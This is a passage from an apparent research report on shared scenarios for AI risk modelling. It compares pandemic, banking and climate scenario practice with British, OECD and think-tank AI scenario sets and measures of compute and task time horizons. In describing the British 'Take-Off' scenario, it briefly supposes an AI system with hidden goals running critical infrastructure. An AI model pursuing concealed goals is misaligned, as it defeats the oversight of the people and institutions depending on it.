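A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because the scenario it assumed didn't happen. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They first compared the scenarios' assumptions with events, then scored the models only on the scenarios closest to what happened, and only for the weeks before an unforeseen variant became dominant.

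The 14 published rounds had 28 axes (questions with a low and a high answer), and data existed to check 19 of them. On 14 of those 19, the actual outcome fell between the two answers for at least half of the period. This is a respectable record, but an outcome between the two answers does not necessarily follow either one, and designers can always improve their results on this test by setting the answers further apart.

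New variants did the most to make the scenarios invalid. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included took over, on average 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. Omicron arrived while the hub was preparing another round and made it obsolete before release. From early 2022 the designers therefore made an unknown future variant one of the two questions. Howerton and colleagues had no data on how far the real variants escaped immunity, so they could not check whether these later rounds were valid. They counted them as valid throughout, which accounts for some of the apparent improvement.

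They scored each projected range by adding its width to a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. For a 95 percent range, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the range (2 ÷ 0.05 = 40). If 210 people enter hospital, a range of 100 to 200 scores 100 + 40 × 10 = 500, while a range of 50 to 250 scores 200 because it contains the true value. The full score combines 11 such ranges with the error of the middle estimate.

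| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the pooled 95% range contained the truth | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| The same for the median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Pooled score divided by the score for assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Pooled score divided by the score of forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Single models were badly overconfident, and pooling their projections removed about two thirds of this overconfidence. Across 42 comparisons (14 rounds and three outcomes), the pooled projection came first 19 times, more often than any single model, and in the top three 39 times. Forecasts made four weeks ahead did better than the pool, as one would expect, because for most of the period they used data that did not exist when the teams made their projections. The hub also had an advantage in this comparison, because the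 evaluators picked its best scenarios afterwards.

The pool predicted turning points poorly. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, it projected a rise only 24 percent of the time. Good scenarios did not guarantee good projections either. The scenarios for the Delta variant covered a range that included how easily it actually spread, yet the teams missed the timing and size of the wave, probably because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. The scenarios closest to events gave the best projections in only 57 percent of comparisons, so the pool's projections were sometimes accurate even though the assumptions behind them were wrong.

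Any evaluation of this kind depends on how closely a scenario must match what happened. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) points out that a lenient rule counts errors that come from the scenario as model errors, and that a strict rule may leave nothing to score.

Officials mostly needed the difference between two scenarios, which can be informative even if both totals are wrong. The hub projected that vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 would prevent 7 to 9 percent of cases, hospital admissions and deaths across all ages between November 2021 and mid-March 2022. The committee that advises the US government on vaccines used this projection when it recommended extending vaccination to that age group. For the 2022 boosters, the hub found that offering them to all adults would cut admissions by more than 20 percent compared with offering them only to people over 50. These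 accounts of the hub's influence come from its own members, but they concern particular decisions and are easier to check than the IPCC authors' general impressions of the SSPs.

### What an AI hub could copy, and what it would lack

Much of the hub's method doesn't depend on anything specific to viruses. AI researchers could agree on four scenarios covering about a year, fix a handful of inputs, and repeat the exercise when a new system makes the old assumptions untenable. They could also follow the hub in building the next surprise into the scenarios, by specifying some with a jump in AI capability and some without, even if they can't say what the jump will be.

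*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes existing shared software for collecting, checking and pooling projections, which its authors expect to make new hubs faster to set up. European modellers had already reused the American hub's infrastructure and methods in 2022. They agreed on their first scenarios in workshops held about every two weeks, and ran four rounds that year.

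People are the larger expense. Many of the American teams began without funding, and Loo and colleagues consider later funding, mostly from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), essential to keeping the hub going. The hub has continued beyond the emergency, and *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026) reports its nineteenth COVID-19 round, with eight teams and five scenarios.

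AI risk research has no equivalent of the weekly count of hospital admissions, which every epidemic team projected and could look up a few weeks later. The hub needed that shared number to pool its models and to find out that they were overconfident. A team studying AI-enabled fraud and one studying AI-assisted bioweapons could use the same scenarios, but their results could not be averaged. Pooling might work within one topic, such as fraud losses in a given country under an agreed definition. For catastrophes that have never happened, researchers could compare their models' reasoning and outputs but could not score them against outcomes.

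A good measure can later become unreliable or unavailable. When Americans began testing themselves at home in early 2022, reported cases became less reliable, and in March 2023 Johns Hopkins University stopped publishing the case and death figures that the hub relied on.

The modellers also had early warning of some surprises. They learned a good deal about Omicron from South African data before the variant dominated in the United States, and those rounds were among the hub's best. AI researchers outside the companies usually can't test a new system until its developer gives them access, so the first public evidence about it may appear at the same time as the system.

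### One recession for every large bank

Bank supervisors set shared scenarios without requiring agreement on them. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes a severe recession and estimates what every large bank would lose in it. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Proposed Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios* (2025) came out on 24 October 2025 and drew five public comments. The Federal Reserve (2026) issued a very similar final version on 4 February, so consultation and revision took less than four months.

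The 2026 stress tests use two scenarios, each with 28 variables such as economic output, unemployment, share prices and interest rates, according to regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026). The baseline follows a survey of private forecasters. The supervisors state that the other scenario, called "severely adverse", is not a forecast. In Moody’s Analytics' charts of the proposed version, unemployment rises 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent.

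The Federal Reserve then runs its own models on data that the banks must report (*2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, 2026). In the 2026 test, 32 banks would together have lost nearly 708 billion dollars, and their combined capital ratio, which measures their cushion against losses, would have fallen from 12.8 to 11.2 percent (*Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*). The results normally help determine how much capital each bank must hold, but this time the Federal Reserve kept the existing requirements until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on its models into account.

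The banks' results are about as comparable as they can be, because the scenario and the models are the same for every bank. But if the models underestimate credit card losses, they do so for all 32 banks, and the official results include no second set of models that would reveal the error. A single recession also tests for only one kind of weakness. Interest rates fall sharply in the 2026 scenario, so a bank that would be in trouble if rates rose could still look healthy.

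Two features would transfer easily to AI. The first is a baseline taken from a regular survey of forecasters, which takes little work to update and spares the designers from defending their own view of the future. The second is a name, such as "severely adverse", that makes the scenario's purpose clear. RCP8.5 might have caused less dispute if it had been given a name like that.

Supervisors can require banks to run the test, but nobody can order a university group to use a given pathway. A government that requires AI companies to assess their risks could name a scenario in the same rule, and independent researchers might then adopt it to check the companies' results. But officials would have little experience to draw on when specifying a severely adverse year for AI, whereas bank supervisors can use past recessions to judge how bad a severe one should be, and they know roughly how borrowers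 behave when they lose their jobs.

### A retracted paper in the central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, has published common climate scenarios since 2020. The scenarios rely partly on integrated assessment models, including the German model that produced the SSP5 marker scenario. The network cannot compel anyone to use them, but its members can use them to test the banks they supervise. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the central banks of Canada and Japan, and the authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong among those that have used them.

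To estimate the income lost to warming, the scenarios need a damage function, a formula that estimates how changes in temperature and rainfall affect the economy. For Phase V, the fifth edition, the network took its formula from a paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The choice was reasonable at the time because the paper had passed peer review at a leading journal, covered more aspects of the climate than average temperature, and allowed the effects of a bad year to last beyond that year, but not forever.

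| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the paper |
| July 2024 | *Nature* corrects some figures printed in the wrong unit |
| November 2024 | NGFS releases Phase V with the paper's damage function |
| August 2025 | *Nature* publishes two critiques, the authors post a revised analysis, and NGFS warns users |
| 3 December 2025 | The authors retract the paper, and NGFS tells users the same day |
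| End of 2026 | NGFS is due to publish scenarios with an updated method |

The critics found that the results changed markedly when they left out a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. They also argued that the paper understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as separate evidence, although a drought or a boom often affects several at once. The authors told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that they "broadly agree" with the criticisms. They had revised their data and methods, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, according to the Potsdam institute's announcement, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025). The revised paper has to go through peer review again.

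By then, the paper's headline figure, damage of 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049, had appeared in many newspapers, and other researchers had cited the paper 168 times. Ortec Finance, which sells risk software to financial institutions, had passed the Phase V figures on to its clients and told them that projected physical damage by mid-century was now two to four times higher. According to the Western Standard, Pielke also names the World Bank, the OECD and the budget offices of the United States and the United Kingdom as users of the estimates. Those bodies could have read the paper directly, so a shared scenario does not explain all of its reach.

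The harm to bank supervision is harder to establish. All the supervisors' tests that Forvis Mazars lists used earlier editions, with a different damage function. These tests were unaffected because the supervisors were slow to update.

NGFS warned users quickly but did not replace the numbers. In August 2025 it told them that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results", relying on the authors' own account, which no one had yet reviewed. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to bear it in mind, announced that a new scientific committee would advise on later editions, and left the numbers in place. No replacement had appeared on the NGFS publications list by 23 October 2026. Pielke objects in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that a body so central to financial regulation should have corrected its formula at once.

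He has a point, but restoring the old damage function would not have been simple. NGFS (2024) had considered it likely to underestimate losses, and previous editions had compensated with more pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. The NGFS switched to mid-range assumptions when it adopted the new function, so restoring the old one alone would have left the likely underestimate uncorrected. Carbon Tracker, a campaign group, thought even the Phase V estimates were far too low.

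The network could at least say exactly which figures to distrust. Its November 2025 note lists every estimate of physical damage from one macroeconomic model, the matching runs of the German integrated assessment model, and anything derived from them. Most results about the cost of cutting emissions did not use the faulty damage function and remained sound, as did a separate set of short-term scenarios. If each central bank had picked its own damage function, fewer would have picked the faulty one, but no one could have warned all its users with a single notice.

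The shared input spread an error to its users, but sharing also made the error easier to trace. Replacing the faulty estimates was slow: Phase V was retracted thirteen months after its release, and users were to wait about another year for new estimates. Estimates of climate damage in 2050 can wait that long, but an AI pathway with a faulty estimate of capability might be obsolete before the correction came out. Its designers should publish two independent estimates of any number that would otherwise rest on a single study, so that users have an alternative if one is retracted. Before release, they could also repeat the critics' simplest test, which is to leave out one country, company or benchmark at a time and check whether the result holds.

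## The AI scenario sets published so far, compared

AI researchers have no counterpart to the central banks' network, but three organisations have published scenario sets that come close to a shared baseline. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four for the OECD. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five narrative scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that names the SSPs among its models.

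The British set is the most explicitly meant for shared use. In her foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes that officials will use it as a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking". Those officials have the same problem as the two fraud teams, since a transport ministry and a health ministry that plan for different amounts of AI in 2030 can't sensibly compare their plans.

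| | UK | OECD | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | February 2026 | July 2025 |
| Latest evidence | Spring 2026 | October 2025 | April 2025 |
| Scenarios | Five | Four, with eight variants | Five, with alternative endings |
| Horizon | 2030, with notes on 2040 | 2030 | 2029 or 2032 |
| Compute | No figures for each scenario | No figures for each scenario | Largest training run, year by year |
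| Capability | One score from 1 to 5 | Nine scores from 1 to 5, plus task lengths | Score on a test of AI research, year by year |
| Deployment | Scores for adoption and for job displacement | Not scored | In the narrative |
| Governance | Score for global cooperation, UK policy left out | Only as a possible cause of faster or slower progress | In the narrative, including treaties |
| Probabilities | None | None | None |

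None of these sets gives yearly values for all four of compute, capability, deployment and governance. A researcher who needs all four couldn't get them by taking one row from each set, because the sets use similar names for different futures.

### From 32 combinations to five stories

The British method dates from 2023, when officials had to finish a first set in time for an AI safety summit that November. They picked five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations they judged implausible or incoherent. From the 13 that remained, experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

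Checking outcomes in pairs is manageable, because five uncertainties with two outcomes each produce only 40 pairs. But each judgement has a large effect, since ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it, which is 8 of the 32. The Centre for Future Generations used the same method with nine parameters. Its staff ruled out an arms race in a world where AI doesn't speed up AI research, which removed 128 of their 512 combinations. A reader who disagrees with that one judgement will think a quarter of the combinations were wrongly excluded.

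The vote was a different kind of filter, since experts were choosing what would be useful to discuss. The designers had also ruled out any largely benign future because they wanted problems for policy to solve, as they explain in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). In that first set, no scenario scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. Leaving out benign futures is a sensible way to stress-test a policy, but a researcher who averaged the harm from AI misuse across the five scenarios would get a figure that partly reflects the designers' preference for difficult cases.

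Hobbs and colleagues considered only one uncertainty, how fast the most capable AI systems might improve. They interviewed nine experts, extrapolated some trends, and described four speeds of progress, called Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues and Accelerates. The scenarios leave out most of what a risk researcher needs to know about society, but this avoids having to decide which imagined societies are coherent.

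All three sets took far less time to produce than the SSPs. The Centre's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and 20 outside experts commented on drafts. Even in that short time, its staff had to rewrite parts, for example when Chinese companies released strong downloadable models and the American lead looked less secure.

### What the British scores measure

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because officials split job displacement from adoption. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each.

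| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and organisations give AI systems little autonomy. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and attackers use them freely. In Augmented Growth, most people work alongside AI and the economy booms. Transformation Economy has the same AI, but two American companies control it, and only half of the workers it displaces find new jobs. In Take-Off, an AI system with hidden goals runs critical infrastructure while the United States and China race each other.

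Giving two societies the same capability is a good idea, and it resembles the climate scenario matrix, in which several societies can share one level of warming. But Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on all five other scores, with cooperation going from 5 to 1, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deployment. If a model projects more fraud in Transformation Economy, researchers can't tell whether the cause is wider adoption, market concentration or the collapse of international cooperation. A research baseline would need at least one pair of scenarios that differ in a single respect.

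The set also has no scenario with very capable AI and good security. The Government Office for Science left it out deliberately because it expects safety measures to lag behind capability, and that may well be realistic. But researchers therefore can't use the set to study what difference better security would make in a world with the most capable systems, which is close to the central question of AI safety research.

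The scores are relative to the date of publication, so comparing them between editions can be misleading. A capability score of 1 in the 2026 edition still means AI well beyond that of June 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. The 2023 predecessor of Open Frontier, called AI "Wild West", scored 3 for capability and featured "moderately capable systems". Open Frontier scores 1, and its AI writes nearly all software. A reader who compared only the scores would conclude that officials had become more pessimistic about AI's abilities, even though the systems they describe had become much stronger.

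### Nine indicators instead of one

A single score hides how uneven AI's abilities are. AI may beat specialists at programming and still fail to load a dishwasher. The OECD's capability indicators, still a trial version, rate AI on nine abilities, each with five levels, where level 5 is roughly human performance. Hobbs and colleagues estimated the levels AI might reach by 2030. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the scores are the same as in late 2024.

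| Ability | Late 2024, and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
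| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in the physical world, which draws on most of the other abilities.

The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, and the eight variants relax that assumption. "Forgetful AI", for instance, starts from Progress Continues and lowers memory, problem solving and social interaction by one level each, on the grounds that a system with a poor memory will also struggle with the other two. "Digital-Only AI" lowers vision and the two physical abilities instead. The last two variants, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, go beyond Progress Accelerates.

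This arrangement would let researchers run a common scenario as a baseline and then the variant that matters to them, so readers would know exactly what had changed. However, the levels are coarse. To use a problem-solving level of 4 in a model of cyberattacks, a researcher has to decide what an AI at that level can do to a bank, and two researchers may decide differently.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time, for seven kinds of task. Their figures for software come from simple rules. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once from the 137 minutes they took as current, then stays at about 4 hours. In Progress Continues, it doubles every seven months and reaches about 24 days by mid-2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and the length reaches about 2 days by the same date. In Progress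 Accelerates, each doubling is 10 percent faster than the last, and the length reaches more than a month.

They call the 10 percent "relatively arbitrary" and show how much the arrival date depends on it. Few scenario designers are this open about how uncertain their numbers are. If each doubling came 30 percent faster, the world of Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027. At 3 percent it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. Two teams could therefore both claim to be using a scenario of accelerating progress and have dates seven years apart.

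Only the Centre for Future Generations gives a value for every year, and it does so for two quantities. The first is the size of the largest training run, which initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest, with growth slowing over time. The second is the score on a test of AI research built by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A score of 0 matches the solution the system is given at the start, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre's staff wrote the stories first and then worked out both sets of figures from them. They advise readers to trust the differences between scenarios more than any single figure.

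Some of these documents contain inconsistencies that would be harmless in a workshop but would matter in a model's input file. The British narrative gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, while the annex on what has changed gives it a 2. The Centre's list of parameters defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation of the discarded combinations defines it as at least one year. A preliminary release, like the one that preceded version 1.0 of the SSP database, would give users time to find such inconsistencies.

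### One label, several futures

Sorting the three sets by speed of progress makes them look more alike than they are. The Centre's stories fit this ordering only approximately, because they mix speed with politics.

| Progress | OECD | UK | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | AI in 2030 resembles that of 2025 | No equivalent | The Plateau: progress levels off by late 2026 |
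| Slows | Tasks that take people hours or days | Slow Burn, Open Frontier: tasks that take people days | No close equivalent |
| Continues | Many digital tasks that take people a month | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy: most of what a remote worker does | Big AI: projects of several weeks by 2027 |
| Accelerates | Human level on seven of nine abilities | Take-Off: better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-off: superintelligence |

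The most confusing label is "continue", because the OECD and British scenarios use it for different levels of capability. In the OECD's version, AI can complete many month-long professional tasks if they are entirely digital, but it reaches the human level on none of the nine indicators, and its social skills stay at 3 out of 5. In the British version, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. Both versions mention month-long tasks, but a remote worker also needs social skills to persuade colleagues, handle clients and notice when a manager has changed her mind. An economist would therefore expect far more job losses from the British version. If two papers each assumed that "progress continues" but used different versions, a reader of their abstracts could easily mistake the difference in their forecasts for a disagreement about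 labour markets.

"A month" can mean a month of round-the-clock work or a month of eight-hour working days. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 35,000 minutes, which is 24 days of round-the-clock work or 73 eight-hour days, about three and a half working months. The OECD narrative for the same scenario mentions tasks of roughly a month, which most readers would take to be about 160 hours of work. The narrative and the calculated figure therefore differ by a factor of between three and four.

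The slowdown begins after 2025 in the OECD's slow scenarios and after 2028 in the British ones, which therefore allow two or three more years of rapid progress. The Centre's Plateau scenario has two endings, and AI progress plateaus in only one of them. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending the result is disappointing and investors leave. In the other it works, rivals copy it, and criminals soon have downloadable agents that can hack at scale. Citing the Plateau without naming the ending therefore gives readers little information about capability.

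### Where the sets put policy

The British scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, for the same reason that the SSPs leave out climate policy, but they include what others do. In Augmented Growth, Britain's allies have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. In Take-Off, the US government has merged the leading American AI companies into a public-private partnership.

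Leaving out British policy works for a British ministry, which can't set US policy. It works less well for someone studying international agreements, because Augmented Growth already includes one and has no matching scenario without it. Leaving out one country's policy makes a scenario neutral only for that country. A French or Indian team would have to remove its own government's actions from the scenarios before it could use them to test that government's policies.

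The Centre's stories include policy decisions throughout. In Diplomacy, an AI incident leads governments to coordinate, and training runs grow much more slowly as a result. A story like this helps officials see how one decision leads to another, but it has no baseline for measuring the effect of that coordination.

The OECD's scenarios come closest to the separation that climate researchers wanted. Hobbs and colleagues give several possible causes for each speed of progress. For example, progress might stall because training methods reach a technical limit, investors lose interest, or governments stop it. Researchers could therefore combine an OECD capability level with different societies and laws, much as climate researchers could pair the RCPs with different societies.

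The climate analogy has a weakness, because the risks after a stall in AI progress depend on what caused it, whereas carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it. If governments stopped progress by treaty, they probably also have inspectors in data centres. If it stalled because investors stopped funding it, there may be no inspectors, and the companies may have cut their safety teams to save money.

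### How the low end has aged

Most of the first British set became unusable within three years. Its designers had warned that parts of it might "soon become dated". When officials revised it for 2026, they kept the uncertainties almost unchanged but rewrote all the evidence and every narrative. They replaced the lowest scenario, AI Disappoints, with Slow Burn, explaining that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. They also merged the two most advanced scenarios. Safety had scored 4 out of 5 in one of those two, but it scores 1 in the successor, Take-Off. The revision suggests that an AI pathway could keep its variables for years while replacing their values often.

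The 2026 sets are already out of date at the lower end. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 has a 50% success rate on software tasks about 4 hours long. The best systems had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the scenario, according to METR figures reported by the Government Office for Science. The faster paths also started too low. Hobbs and colleagues give 217 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives only about six and a half hours by February 2026. Much of the gap arose because the evidence cut-off was October 2025, four months before publication.

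Slow Burn and Open Frontier have a different problem, which is that AI already seems better at research than they assume it will be in 2030. The lowest British capability score describes AI that helps with scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", and both narratives add that it remains poor at producing new insights in 2030. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model did this with no human input. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, also with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

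The scenarios are still partly defensible. AI learns fastest where answers can be checked, as mathematical proofs can. The British evidence review warns that progress in mathematics and programming may not carry over to work such as designing experiments, and nothing in the list of solved problems refutes that. Slow Burn already has AI that outperforms experts at programming, cybersecurity and optimisation, so officials could add mathematics to those fields and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged.

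That repair would not be enough. In the British set, only the middle trajectory, in which progress continues to 2030, lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts. AI has met that part of the description about four years early. Progress in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, so its AI in 2030 ought to be clearly better than the AI of 2026. A description that AI has already overtaken can't serve as the low end unless systems get worse. The other half of Slow Burn, in which organisations are reluctant to hand work over to AI, has not failed in this way, because solving a famous problem doesn't force organisations to change how they work.

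The Plateau made more specific claims, and they have proved less accurate. Özcan and colleagues were right that programming agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. But in their scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, partly because companies lack the investment to train larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about 81 billion dollars in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. A plateau could still begin in 2027 or 2028, but a study that used this version would start from an inaccurate account of 2026.

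In each of these failures, AI progress overtook a slow scenario. The best AI systems rarely become less capable, so each advance raises the lowest level still possible for 2030 and can rule out a slow scenario years ahead of its date. A fast scenario for 2030 is much harder to rule out until 2030 is close. In climate research, by contrast, events overtook the hottest pathway. Designers of AI pathways should therefore check the slow scenarios most often.

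Scenarios defined by a rule are easier to check and update than scenarios written as stories. Progress Stalls sets the task length for 2030 at double the current one, so anyone can put in February's figure of 12 hours and get 24. Slow Burn is a story, so updating it would require new text on science, jobs and perhaps security, and another round of review.

### Who has used the sets so far

The best-documented user of an AI scenario set is Britain's Department of Health and Social Care. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first scenario set to test policies, and it describes the health department's case in detail. The department treated high AI capability as a given, dropped the two slow scenarios, and redefined some of the uncertainties. For example, "global cooperation" came to mean whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much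 influence it has over international standards.

These were reasonable choices for people planning a health service, and the question of whether Britain should build its own AI is probably more useful to them than US-China relations. But if the defence ministry keeps the original definition, the two departments will use the same term for different things. The British guidance encourages departments to develop their own versions but, unlike the SSP framework, doesn't limit what they can change.

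The sets also draw on one another. The Centre cites the first British set to support its choice of method. The second British set lists the OECD paper in its references, and its three capability trajectories closely follow the OECD's upper three. Take-Off also repeats the first part of a sentence about robots from Progress Accelerates word for word, but omits the caveat that most robots still lag behind humans. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, gave feedback on the Centre's scenarios and appears among the outside experts for the 2026 British set. This exchange has probably improved all three, but it also means that they aren't three independent opinions where they agree, for instance on AI that handles month-long tasks by 2030 if progress continues.

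Hobbs and colleagues also thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for discussions and input, and Bengio was one of their nine interviewees. These contacts would make it easy for the review to use the OECD's scenarios. Because many governments read the review, it could spread a common vocabulary faster than any single ministry. But describing four possible speeds of progress would not by itself make risk estimates comparable. Research teams would also have to run their own models on the scenarios, as climate researchers do with the SSPs.

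These scenarios would need more numbers first. Suppose the two fraud teams agreed to use Augmented Growth. For deployment in 2030, they would learn that around half of businesses have adopted AI, about as fast as people took up smartphones, but not how many people use it, how many payments it handles or how many of those it may approve alone. Each team would have to supply these figures itself, so their results could differ as much as before.

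## Which AI trends can be measured well enough to standardise

To put a quantity into a pathway, researchers need a unit, a starting value and a rule for how it grows. World population has all three, because it is counted in people, censuses supply the starting value, and fertility and mortality determine growth. The two fraud teams would need the same for the payments that AI systems approve on their own, but nobody publishes that series. Compute comes closest to meeting the three requirements, and governance is the furthest from meeting them.

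### Compute

The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and anyone who knows the hardware can calculate it easily. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The run then takes 100,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish these inputs for their largest models, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates them from outside the companies.

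Hobbs and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, report that the compute used to train the most advanced models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Over the same period, the amount of training data grew 2.6-fold a year and the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns, grew 2.4-fold. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so these rates would imply 6.2-fold annual growth in compute. The figures could all still be right, because the series may cover different models and many recent models use only some of their parameters at each step. "More than quadrupled" is imprecise, but it could be good enough for a pathway. Over four years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 256 and fivefold growth multiplies it by 625, which is 2.4 times as much.

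Other measures of compute grow much more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024. If the largest run grows fourfold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.3-fold, the run's share of the stock rises ninefold in four years. That can't go on for long, so either the stock has to grow faster or the runs have to grow more slowly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar limit on the training that teaches models to reason. The compute used for it was growing so fast that this growth would probably have to slow by 2026, as it approached all the training compute available.

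Physical limits also constrain the growth rule, which helps anyone designing a pathway. In 2024 Epoch AI looked at electricity, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030, and that electricity was the tightest limit.

Quantified pathways already exist for data centre electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published four cases in April 2025. In the Base Case, use grows by 15 percent a year, from about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. The cases diverge after 2030.

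| IEA case | What differs | Data-centre electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and builders meet fewer bottlenecks | More than 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current policies and industry plans | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in Base, with better chips and software | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, and bottlenecks delay construction | About 700 TWh |

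These cases have a unit, a starting value and a stated reason for each difference. Most AI scenarios lack at least one of these. But electricity use is a poor measure of AI use. The figures include data centres that stream films and store email, and two of the cases fall below the Base Case for different reasons. In High Efficiency, the world uses as much AI as in the Base Case but needs less electricity to run it, while in Headwinds it uses less AI. A risk researcher who used only the electricity figures would treat both as futures with less AI.

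### How METR measures capability

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours, a unit most people understand without training. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI system then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to estimate the system's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

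A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The even chance of success is also an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

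METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have complete instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR times people who are new to the problem, so an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so one number can't represent them.

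An AI system's measured time horizon also depends on the success rate required. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR put the time horizon of the best public systems of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success and 1.5 hours for 80 percent. Someone modelling an AI that pays a company's bills would want the figure for 99 percent, but METR can't measure that accurately without many more very short tasks.

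### Extending the trend to 2030

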